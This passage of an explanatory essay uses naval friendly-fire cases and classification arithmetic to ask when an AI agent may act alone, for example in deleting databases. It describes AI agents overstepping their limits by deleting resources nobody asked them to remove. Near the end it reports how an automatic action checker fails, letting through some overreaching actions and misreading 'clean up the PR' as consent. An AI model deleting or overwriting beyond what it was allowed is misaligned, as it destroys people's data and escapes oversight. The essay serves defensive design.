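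Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was diving "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

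Crowe's argument has some force. The contact came from a military airfield, flew straight towards the ship and answered none of the warnings. Iranian military aircraft had been seen using civilian air routes and transponder codes, so neither could prove that a contact was harmless. But David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles away, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner using less advanced equipment. He pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter react, but he saw no reaction and no sign of a fighter's own radar, and he watched the aircraft climb. Cox writes that Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed Vincennes had better information than he did.

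The setting made the mistake more likely. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its methods for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, while more than a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. He recommended, among other things, telling Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. This would have made airliners easier to distinguish by changing how they flew, not the sensors. Crist rejected the message, arguing that the international civil aviation authorities were already dealing with the matter.

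The crew's version also became the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out after the inquiry that Crowe had initially told the public the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. The tapes showed that both claims were wrong.

### Gettysburg: silence from friendly aircraft

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. In the early hours of 22 December, the crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for more missiles and fired at two of them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the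 two airmen in one jet saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The crew of the other jet saw a missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them.

The jets' flight path made them hard to identify, because aircraft landing on a carrier fly towards the carrier group, just as an anti-ship missile does. The crew therefore needed other evidence, mainly IFF replies and data from Link 16, a network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities.

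Neither Link 16 nor the IFF system was reliable. Link 16 had deteriorated over the preceding weeks and failed for about three hours that evening, though Marine Corps Times reports that it came back more than two hours before the shots. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, and the crew members who came on duty while the jets were returning didn't know about the problem, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser had also reduced its main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning. People on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets showed up on their screens as "unknown".

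Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who once commanded Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships under attack had to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is in effect the "weapons free" order. Eyer adds that Aegis automatically sends a coded challenge before it fires and won't shoot at an aircraft that gives the correct reply. This safeguard fails when the identification friend or foe (IFF) system loses a reply, because a friendly jet then looks the same as an enemy missile that never sent one. An AI agent would have the same weakness if it checked files against a list of approved programs and treated a failed lookup as proof that a file wasn't on the list.

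The crew still had other chances to notice that the jet was friendly. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, says that one operator had received a correct reply from the jet earlier. Another recognised its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the computer didn't pass the message on. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

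The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, reached a similar conclusion about the people involved. Crew members across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". After the first shot, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it.

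The crew had practised little with the rest of the group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew had no part in planning that night's strikes, and some of the watch team didn't know when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

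Bad training and faulty equipment both seem to have contributed to the incident. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists insufficient joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention faulty equipment. However, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A better crew might have held fire, though it would still have seen the same unknown contacts on its screens.

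### How much did a human decision help?

In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said it was investigating the cause. Later press reports, summarised in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggested that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles, so the loss may turn out to be a purely human mistake.

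No inquiry into the loss of the three F-15Es appears to have published a conclusion. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still described the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures list the three jets as friendly-fire losses, but this doesn't establish who fired or why. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The investigation into that loss has only begun.

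The cases with completed investigations are more informative. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg each personally decided to fire, and a Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado. None of these decisions corrected the identification. The Patriot crew had almost no information beyond the computer's label. On Vincennes, Rogers had less accurate information than his computer because the people relaying it had misread or misreported it. On Gettysburg, the people who knew the jet was friendly failed to get through to the captain. Carlson identified his contact correctly after looking at its climb for himself and testing how it reacted to his radar. A person's approval seems to help when they have independent evidence and enough time to use it, but otherwise they seem mostly to accept the machine's label.

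These cases do not show that human approval is useless, because they are all failures, and correct decisions to hold fire rarely lead to an investigation. In the month before Flight 655, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, by Fogarty's count, without shooting any of them down. Rogers let the airliner come closer than the 20 miles at which he had planned to fire. Nobody knows how many of those 150 aircraft an automatic system with the same information would have hit.

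The cases also show why a list of distinctive targets isn't enough for granting autonomy. People on the carrier knew that the F/A-18 Gettysburg destroyed was friendly, and if Eyer's sources are right, so did an operator on the cruiser until the radar lost it. The aircraft became hard to distinguish from a missile only for one ship, with faulty equipment, while it was flying home during an attack. How distinctive a target is therefore depends on the sensor, the setting and the moment as well as the target itself. A standing permission to fire at missiles might have been reasonable for Gettysburg on a night when its IFF was working and no friendly aircraft were due back. That permission should have lapsed when the IFF failed, but the watch on duty didn't know about the failure.

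## How can one measure whether a class of targets is unambiguous?

Richard Moyes, who wrote Article 36's paper on target profiles, uses two overlapping circles to illustrate the problem. One circle holds everything a weapon's users intend to attack, and the other holds everything that matches its target profile. Correct hits lie where the circles overlap, and false positives and false negatives lie outside the overlap. The more closely the circles coincide, the less ambiguous the class of targets is for that system.

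The things that set off a pressure mine match its intended targets poorly because the mine senses only weight. Both a soldier and a farmer would set off a 10-kilogram trigger, and both an armoured car and a school bus would set off a 150-kilogram one. Raising the trigger weight further wouldn't solve the problem, because many civilian lorries are heavier than military jeeps, so the designer would have to measure something other than weight. Moyes contrasts this with a weapon that recognises individual enemy ships by their sound, which few other objects would match.

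The circles don't show how many objects of each kind the system will meet. Moyes also describes a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If it fires once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. That number can change from day to day while the weapon and its profile stay the same.

### Overlapping scores

Most software, unlike a landmine, gives each object a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the inbox agent scores messages from 0 to 100 for how much they look like unwanted newsletters, and deletes everything above a threshold. The messages its owner wants to keep average 40 points and the unwanted newsletters average 60. In both groups the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of each group lies within 10 points of its average.

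| Threshold | Wanted messages deleted | Unwanted newsletters missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 70 | 0.13% | 84% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the two groups' scores must lie further apart. A common measure of this separability is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 2 for these newsletters. For expired login codes, the averages might be 20 and 80, a gap of 6 standard deviations, and a threshold of 50 would misjudge about 0.13% of each group. Real scores rarely form neat bell curves, and a few odd messages far from the average can cause most of the damage, so it is safer to count errors on real examples than to calculate them from averages.

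Some of the overlap will remain however good the model is. Suppose ten messages look identical to the agent in every respect it can observe, and the owner wants three of them. The best the agent can do is treat all ten as unwanted and be wrong about three. The lowest error rate that any classifier (a program that sorts objects into classes) could achieve is called the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) explains that one can calculate it by averaging, over all objects, the chance that the best possible guess is wrong. It is zero only if the two classes don't overlap. If the inbox held equal numbers of both kinds of message, the Bayes error would be 16% for the newsletters and 0.13% for the login codes.

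The Bayes error depends on what the system can observe. A record of which newsletters the owner opens would probably lower it, but a larger model with the same information could not have an error rate below it. The Bayes error also depends on how common the targets are, so it is a poor basis for permissions on its own. If one message in 10,000 is unwanted, an agent that never deletes anything is wrong only 0.01% of the time. Reporting the false positive and false negative rates separately is more useful.

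### When human judges disagree

To measure either rate, somebody must decide which objects really are proper targets, and disagreement between people limits how low an error rate the test can establish. If a typical judge differs from the majority on 5% of messages, a system that always matched the majority would still appear to be wrong 5% of the time when tested against that judge's answers. One couldn't use those answers to show that its error rate is 0.1%.

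Ishida and colleagues use such disagreement to estimate the Bayes error. If 40 of 50 people call an object a proper target, they treat the probability that it is one as 80%. Their estimate for sorting small grey pictures of clothes into two groups was about 3.5%. For the decision to accept or reject a paper at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, they used reviewers' scores in place of votes, and their estimates for 2017 to 2023 ranged from 6.8% to 9.6%. It is plausible that the error is higher for papers, since people can recognise clothes more reliably than they can judge the quality of a paper.

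The method can make a class look less ambiguous than it is. With only one judge per object, every probability is 0% or 100%, so the estimated Bayes error is zero. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama's *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) proves that having too few judges biases the estimate downwards, and that the bias shrinks faster as judges are added if the classes are well separated. It also shows that the bias was below 0.3 percentage points for one well-separated set of pictures with about 50 judges per picture. A company that collects one label per object, as many do, cannot tell from those labels how ambiguous its targets are.

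Disagreement among human judges can also make a class look more ambiguous than it is. Ishida and colleagues found an image classifier that made fewer errors than the minimum they had estimated was possible. They traced the problem to the labels. The original labels came largely from the search terms that had found the full-size pictures, but the judges had seen shrunken, blurry versions and were unsure partly because of the blur.

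Ushio and colleagues show that when experts or a language model give percentages instead of votes, the estimated Bayes error can be badly wrong even if the percentages are perfectly calibrated. Percentages are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the objects rated at 80% turn out to be proper targets. If a tenth of all messages are unwanted, a judge who answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated. The estimated Bayes error would be 10%, even if anyone who read the messages could sort them without a mistake. Ushio and colleagues found a correction that works as long as the ratings put the objects in the right order.

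More information settles some disagreements but not others. Two doctors who disagree about a scan may agree once they see a sharper image. But two moderators may both understand a joke perfectly and still disagree about whether it is hate speech, and then somebody has to choose a definition before anyone can measure an error rate.

### Why rare targets are harder

Suppose a system detects 99% of proper targets and mistakes 0.1% of protected objects for targets. How often its actions are correct still depends on the base rate of proper targets. The table shows the results for a million objects.

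| Share that are proper targets | Proper targets hit | Protected objects hit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |

The system is equally good at telling the objects apart in every row, but the last row has so many protected objects that 0.1% of them outnumber the targets ten to one. The Patriot batteries in Iraq, surrounded by friendly aircraft, were in a similar position.

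The same calculation is easier with odds. A match multiplies the odds that an object is a proper target by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 99% divided by 0.1%, or 990. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 990 to 1, while starting odds of 1 to 9,999 become roughly 1 to 10.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects intrusions. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. If the software caught every hostile record and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its flags would be correct. With the same false positive rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be correct. If the false positive rate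 rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be correct, even with perfect detection.

Axelsson assumed these figures rather than measuring them, and networks have changed a great deal since 1999. But his conclusion depends mainly on attacks being rare, and he expected faster computers to produce more harmless records without a matching increase in attacks. He also thought that a security officer who kept seeing false alarms would soon ignore them all. If an agent had standing permission to delete or disconnect whatever it flagged, each false alarm would also do direct damage.

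### How sure is sure enough?

How much precision an agent needs depends on what its errors cost. Let p be the probability that an object is a proper target. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against a protected object and C_FN the cost of letting a proper target through. If the agent acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

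p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If wrongly deleting a message is 50 times as bad as leaving junk in the inbox, the agent should delete a message only if it is more than 50/51, or about 98%, sure that the message is junk. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the rule in this form, drawing on *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

The required certainty can also be very low. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. He supposes that refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, that refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, and that approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is honest and loses the whole amount if it isn't. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 payment only if it is above about 40%. Most of the large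 payments it refused could be honest. An agent might therefore have good reason to act alone on a very ambiguous class of targets if its mistakes did little enough harm.

The false positive rate a system must achieve depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common targets are. If acting on a protected object is 50 times as bad as missing a target, the system detects 99% of targets, and targets and protected objects are equally common, it could wrongly match almost 2% of protected objects and its matches would still be reliable enough to act on. If only one object in 10,000 is a target, that limit falls to about 2 protected objects in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, a tester would need to run about 1.5 million protected objects through it without a single false positive.

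The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier produces estimates too close to 0% or 100%, and Ishida and colleagues found similar overconfidence in neural networks. An agent that reports 98% certainty may be right much less than 98% of the time. Ling and Sheng suggest that if the agent's scores still rank objects in the right order, developers can choose the threshold by testing it on examples with known answers instead of relying on the percentages.

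If missing a target is bad enough, the rule also means acting against objects that are probably protected, which many people would reject. A navy that considered losing a ship ten times as bad as shooting down an airliner would fire at any contact with more than a 9% chance of being hostile. Anyone who thinks the passengers have a right not to be shot at will want a minimum level of certainty, however great the threat to the ship. The same could apply to a bank's customers, though with much less at stake.

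### The option of asking a person

So far the agent has had to act or do nothing. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed classifiers that could also decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the resulting rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should output yes when the estimated probability of yes is above 80%, output no when it is below 20%, and decline in between.

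The rule can be adapted to an agent whose two errors are not equally harmful. Suppose that leaving junk in the inbox does 1 unit of harm, deleting a letter does 50, and interrupting the owner does 0.5. Assume for now that her answer is always right. The agent should delete a message without asking only if it is more than 99% sure the message is junk, since below that the expected harm of deleting exceeds the harm of asking. If it is less than 50% sure, it should leave the message where it is. Between 50% and 99% it should ask. Being able to ask raises the certainty needed to delete alone from 98% to 99%. If a question did as much harm as a piece of junk, asking would never be worthwhile.

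People aren't always right, however. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue that whether a system should pass on a case depends on how good the person is at that kind of case. They call their method learning to defer. In their example, a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is unreliable on a type without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor seems sensible unless the doctor is even worse at them, in which case the program should decide. Consulting the Patriot crew about the Tornado added little for a similar reason.

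Human attention is also limited. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer a question itself or send it to a queue of human experts. Each question in the queue makes later ones wait longer, so the best policy depends on the backlog as well as the model's accuracy. As the queue grows, the model should answer more questions itself, and when the queue is full it must answer any new question. In tests on medical exam questions, a method that ignored the queue did much worse when experts were slow.

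Letting an agent act alone on less evidence when the queue for human review is full makes sense for exam questions, but it could be dangerous when the agent has an opponent. An attacker could flood the queue with doubtful cases to make the agent do this. Navies accept a similar risk when they switch Aegis to its automatic mode to defend against a mass attack, but they do so deliberately and a crew keeps watch. An agent with a full queue could instead take no action against doubtful objects, although the attacker might want that too.

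Saketos and colleagues identify another problem with acting alone. Their system can check the model's answer to a question only if an expert has also reviewed it. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy on some type of question, it stops sending that type to experts and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. They therefore use a cautious estimate, near the bottom of the range the evidence supports, until enough expert answers have come in. An inbox agent could have the same problem, because an owner who never sees a deleted message can't complain about it. Checking a random sample of its deletions would be one remedy.

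### Why past accuracy may not last

A measured error rate describes the objects in the test. It can mislead most simply when the base rate changes, and Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability for that change. Suppose a system correctly reports a 98% chance that an object is a proper target in a place where half of all objects are targets. In a place where only one in 100 is a target, the same evidence would justify a probability of 33%. The correction assumes that only the proportions of proper targets and protected objects have changed, and that each group looks the same as before. It would work if an inbox started receiving more newsletters, but not if the newsletters started to look like personal letters.

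Unfamiliar objects cause a different kind of error. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a system to decline a case. One is ambiguity, where the system can't reliably classify objects like the one it has detected, often because the classes overlap. The other is novelty, where the object is unlike anything in the training data. Novelty can come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the world or examples built to deceive the system. More training data can help with novelty but can't remove a genuine overlap between classes.

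A threshold on the agent's certainty won't reliably catch unfamiliar objects, because a model can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. The agent needs a separate check on whether the object resembles those in its tests. The tow plane that Yugiri's Phalanx gun shot down matched the gun's target profile well. A check for unusual settings might have stopped the gun, since its usual targets aren't towed by friendly aircraft.

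Article 36 worries that people can't predict the mistakes of target profiles built by machine learning, because whatever triggers a false positive may look nothing like a target to a human. In a later policy note, the group proposes banning weapons if their commanders don't know what characteristics will trigger them, or if their profiles change during use without a commander's approval. Such a ban would be hard to apply to AI agents, because most of them rely on learned models. But an agent could use its model to investigate and act alone only when the target matches a simple written rule.

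Opponents can also change their behaviour in response to the system. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting how well children do. The paper models this as a game in which one player publishes a rule and the other can spend resources to change how it applies to them, which they do whenever the gain is worth more than the resources spent.

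A robust rule therefore relies on features that people can't change without much effort or loss. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malware. He can easily change the wording, but removing the link would defeat the message's purpose. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how much effort or loss each change would mean for a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions were partly wrong. They argue that keeping the rule secret is less dependable, because rules leak and people can often work them out from the results.

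In war, an opponent can disguise a proper target as a protected object. During the First World War, Britain used Q-ships, armed ships disguised as merchant vessels, to lure German submarines to the surface. This made it harder to trust that real merchant ships were harmless. Iranian military aircraft that used civilian transponder codes likewise made it harder to trust that Flight 655 was a civilian plane. The law of war forbids killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but a weapon's designers can't assume that everyone will obey it.

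An opponent can also make a protected object look like a proper target. If an agent removes any post that enough users have reported, a group that dislikes the author can organise false reports. For an agent with standing permission, this may be a worse problem than evasion, because the agent itself does the harm. Evasion produces a false negative, which other defences may still catch. But it can also lead to false positives later, when designers broaden the profile to catch new disguises. Axelsson pointed out that more general attack patterns raise the risk of false alarms.

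### Five conditions

Together, the military cases and the arithmetic suggest five conditions that a class of targets should meet before an agent acts on it autonomously. These conditions are not an established test, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

| Condition | A class that passes | A class that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is a target by nature | Enemy warships | Civilian trucks that soldiers have requisitioned |
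| The system can recognise it | Files that match known malware byte for byte | Newsletters that the owner no longer wants |
| Its status is stable | Expired login codes | Customer accounts that a thief has taken over |
| It is hard to imitate or plant | Incoming missiles, since few people could make an airliner fly like one | Posts that many users have reported |
| The system meets it where protected objects are few | Fast, low contacts heading for a ship on the open sea | The same contacts during an air show |

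The weapons that navies already trust do well on the first and last of these. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that automated guns such as Phalanx have mostly faced targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. He expects artificial intelligence to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and settings.

Sari also points out that although every mobile rocket launcher is a military target by nature, this doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher "rather than a lorry". He argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, so a commander can't fully meet it when switching the weapon on. By his reading, the ICRC suggests that the commander must complete the verification before launch. If Sari is right, the commander must choose a suitable class,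 and the weapon must then recognise each object that belongs to it. Similarly, the owner of an inbox agent could decide that expired login codes are fair targets, but she would rely on the agent to establish that a given message is one.

The first condition, whether something is a target by nature or by use, is useful as an early warning, though it arguably matters little if the system can recognise the target and the target's status is stable. Whatever makes something a target by use often lies outside the object, where the system may not be able to observe it. A requisitioned truck may look the same as it did the day before. Expired login codes are a mild exception, because the agent can read the date, even though they become useless through the passage of time rather than anything in the message.

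Stability has to be measured over a stated period. The ICRC argues that a target's legal status should last from a weapon's activation to its strike, which may be a few hours. An agent's standing permission might run for months, and the owner could change her mind about a newsletter several times in that period.

What counts as "few" in the fifth condition depends on how well the system recognises its targets. An inbox may hold thousands of letters for every expired code, but if the profile wrongly matches only one letter in ten million, the letters hardly matter. A system that wrongly matches one in a thousand needs a setting with far fewer non-targets. In a policy note, Article 36 asks governments whether weapons that can't tell certain civilian objects from military ones should be kept out of places where the two are mixed. It also asks about limits on a weapon's area, running time and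 number of strikes. For software, a cap on the number of actions would be useful even when the measured error rate is low. If the inbox agent could delete no more than 20 messages a day, the owner would lose at most 20 letters to a mistake in its profile before she had a chance to look.

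## How would the rule be written into an AI agent's permissions?

Suppose a company has 2,000 databases and tells an agent to delete the test databases that nobody uses any more. Developers create test databases to try out code and often forget about them. Leaving a forgotten one in place wastes a little storage, but deleting a live database, which might hold the company's orders, could halt the business. The agent's account can delete any of the 2,000, so the company has to decide which ones the agent may delete without asking.

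### From a target class to a standing permission

One possible procedure has five steps. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. A person names one action and one target class, here deleting unused test databases. The permission doesn't cover renaming them or deleting unused servers. She also has to define "unused", because two owners may disagree about it.
2. Engineers write a target profile and test it where the agent will work. They run it over the company's own databases without deleting anything, then ask the owner of each match whether it really was an unused test database.
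3. The engineers calculate a lower confidence bound on the profile's precision, roughly the worst precision that is still compatible with the test results. The company grants standing permission only if this bound clears the cost threshold.
4. The permission carries a cap and an expiry date, such as five deletions a day for 30 days. It ends early if the agent's model, its tools or the company's naming habits change.
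5. The agent refers every other database to a person, including any match above the daily cap.

Ordinary software around the agent has to enforce these limits. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a limit the user states in conversation can disappear when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

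Suppose the company considers one wrong deletion as bad as 200 unnecessary questions. If people always answered the agent's questions correctly, deleting without asking would be worthwhile only at a precision above 99.5%, meaning fewer than one deletion in 200 was wrong.

The lower bound matters because an agent can get a perfect score on a short test by luck. If all 20 matches in a test are correct, the measured precision is 100%, but the 95% lower bound is only 86%. The bound reaches 99% after about 300 matches without a mistake and 99.5% after about 600. These figures assume that mistakes occur independently. If one team gave 40 live databases misleading names, a sample that missed this team's databases would overestimate precision, and without the cap the agent could make all 40 mistakes in a row.

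### Three profiles for an unused test database

The engineers might try three profiles, with these invented results:

| Profile | Matches tested | Correct | Lower bound on precision | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name contains "test" | 300 | 276 | 89% | "latest_orders", a live database |
| Nobody has connected for 90 days | 200 | 150 | 70% | Last year's accounts, which auditors open every spring |
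| This agent created it in this session | 600 | 600 | 99.5% | A database that a colleague has since started using |

The company could exclude "latest_orders" by matching "test" only as a whole word. But a name reflects what somebody intended when they created the database, and a prototype can go into service under its old name. Anyone with permission to rename a database can also move it into the target class, by accident or on purpose. The profile also misses test databases with names like "scratch_ana".

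The server can measure precisely how long a database has been idle, but the company cares whether anyone will need it later. Backups, for example, sit idle until somebody needs them. If the connection log breaks, every database looks idle, much as friendly jets looked unidentified to the crew of USS Gettysburg.

Combining the two profiles would help. Suppose 120 databases have "test" in their names and have been idle for 90 days, and their owners confirm that all 120 are unused. The lower bound would be 97.5%, which still isn't enough. The company may not own enough old test databases to prove the profile is safe. In the meantime, the agent could propose deletions for owners to confirm, and each answer would add to the evidence.

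Recorded origin is the clearest mark of the three. When the agent creates a database, the server returns a unique identifier, and the software around the agent stores it in a log that the agent can't edit. Before a deletion, the software checks the database's identifier against the log. The match doesn't depend on how people name databases, so renaming another database can't make it match. Recorded origin is also easy to test because engineers can create and delete 600 databases in a copy of the system, whereas testing the other two profiles means questioning hundreds of owners.

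Those rehearsals test the log but not what colleagues do with a database afterwards. Somebody might load real data into it an hour after the agent creates it, or the user might have asked for a permanent database. So the software should also check that the agent marked the database as temporary when creating it and that no other account has connected since.

A bigger weakness is that this profile covers almost nothing the company wanted to delete, because the databases that developers forgot last year weren't created in the agent's current session. The company could let the agent delete what it created itself and send the owners a list of the old databases. It could also keep the log for months so that the agent can recognise more of what it created, but that gives other people more time to start using those resources.

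### Proposals published in 2026

Several recent proposals contain parts of this procedure. The closest is by Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, who define an action by its object as well as by the operation and the tool. Deleting one database is therefore a different action from deleting another. They call the set of actions an agent may take alone its delegation envelope. The agent may take action *a* alone if

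Pr(*a* is authorised) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent asks at the edge of the envelope, and outside it refers the matter upwards or does nothing.

Their main example is an agent that rebooks business trips. It may hold a new fare by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. It asks when the extra cost is near that limit, and it can't change an international trip without approval. They also point out that two steps that are each permitted may be forbidden together, such as drafting a payment instruction and then approving it. The framework is conceptual and gives no method for estimating the probability that an action is authorised. For a class like test databases, a tested profile could supply part of that estimate.

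Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies software that intercepts each action before it happens and can allow it, deny it, modify it, require a person's approval or defer it. In Errico's example of deferral, an agent starts changing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance period, and there is too little context to tell whether this is legitimate. Deferral would suit an idle database well, because the agent could wait for the owner to reply.

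Under Errico's specification, the software assesses the target mainly through the user's request. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but the software may allow it if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data". That request makes clear that the user wants test data deleted, but not which records are test data, and deleting the wrong ones would halt the company's business.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the expiry date. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, which can specify particular resources and limits. The system reduces that authority when the evidence behind it no longer applies, and gives each change a new version number. If a trade approved under version 41 is still in a queue when version 42 begins, the system rejects it. Similarly, a company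 could approve the deletion of a database in the morning and cancel the approval if a colleague connected to the database at noon. Shajari tested the system only on simulated trading.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for use at ExxonMobil. The framework separates what an agent can do from what it may do, as Feng and colleagues do, and rates each on its own five-level scale. Reviewers set the permitted level for a whole system by considering risk, reversibility and accountability. For example, they count an agent's changes to stored code as reversible, but not its commands to a chemical plant.

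That framework doesn't treat the agent's ability to recognise its targets as a separate question. A database agent would have the same level for its own temporary databases as for everyone else's, unless the company registered them as two systems. As with the inbox, rules attached to a deletion tool can't distinguish between targets. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails can distinguish such cases, using 50 scenarios, each in four authorisation contexts.

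### How coding agents approve actions automatically

Claude Code has a setting called auto mode in which a second model, the checker, reviews actions in place of the user. The software first applies any fixed rules the user has set, then approves most actions that only read data and most edits to files in the working folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the checker.

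Anthropic's default rules resemble the three database profiles:

- The checker blocks changes to a shared computing cluster that select their targets by label and so catch other users' jobs.
- It blocks deletions in shared temporary folders that select files by age or name pattern rather than by exact path.
- It blocks the deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name.
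- It allows the agent to delete "the exact jobs Claude created earlier in the same session".

Anthropic hasn't published a precision test for each rule, but its engineers seem to trust labels, age and recorded origin in much the same order. A user who wants to unblock a dangerous action must name the specific target, and the approval normally covers one action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This limit counts only blocked actions, so it wouldn't stop an agent whose wrong deletions all get through, but a cap on deletions would.

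Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the checker. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could easily be as low as 9% or as high as 30%. Anthropic calls a wrongly allowed action a false negative because the checker's job is to catch dangerous actions. If the checker's job is instead described as identifying valid targets, wrongly letting the agent delete a database is a false positive, because the database was accepted as a target when it shouldn't have been.

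In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

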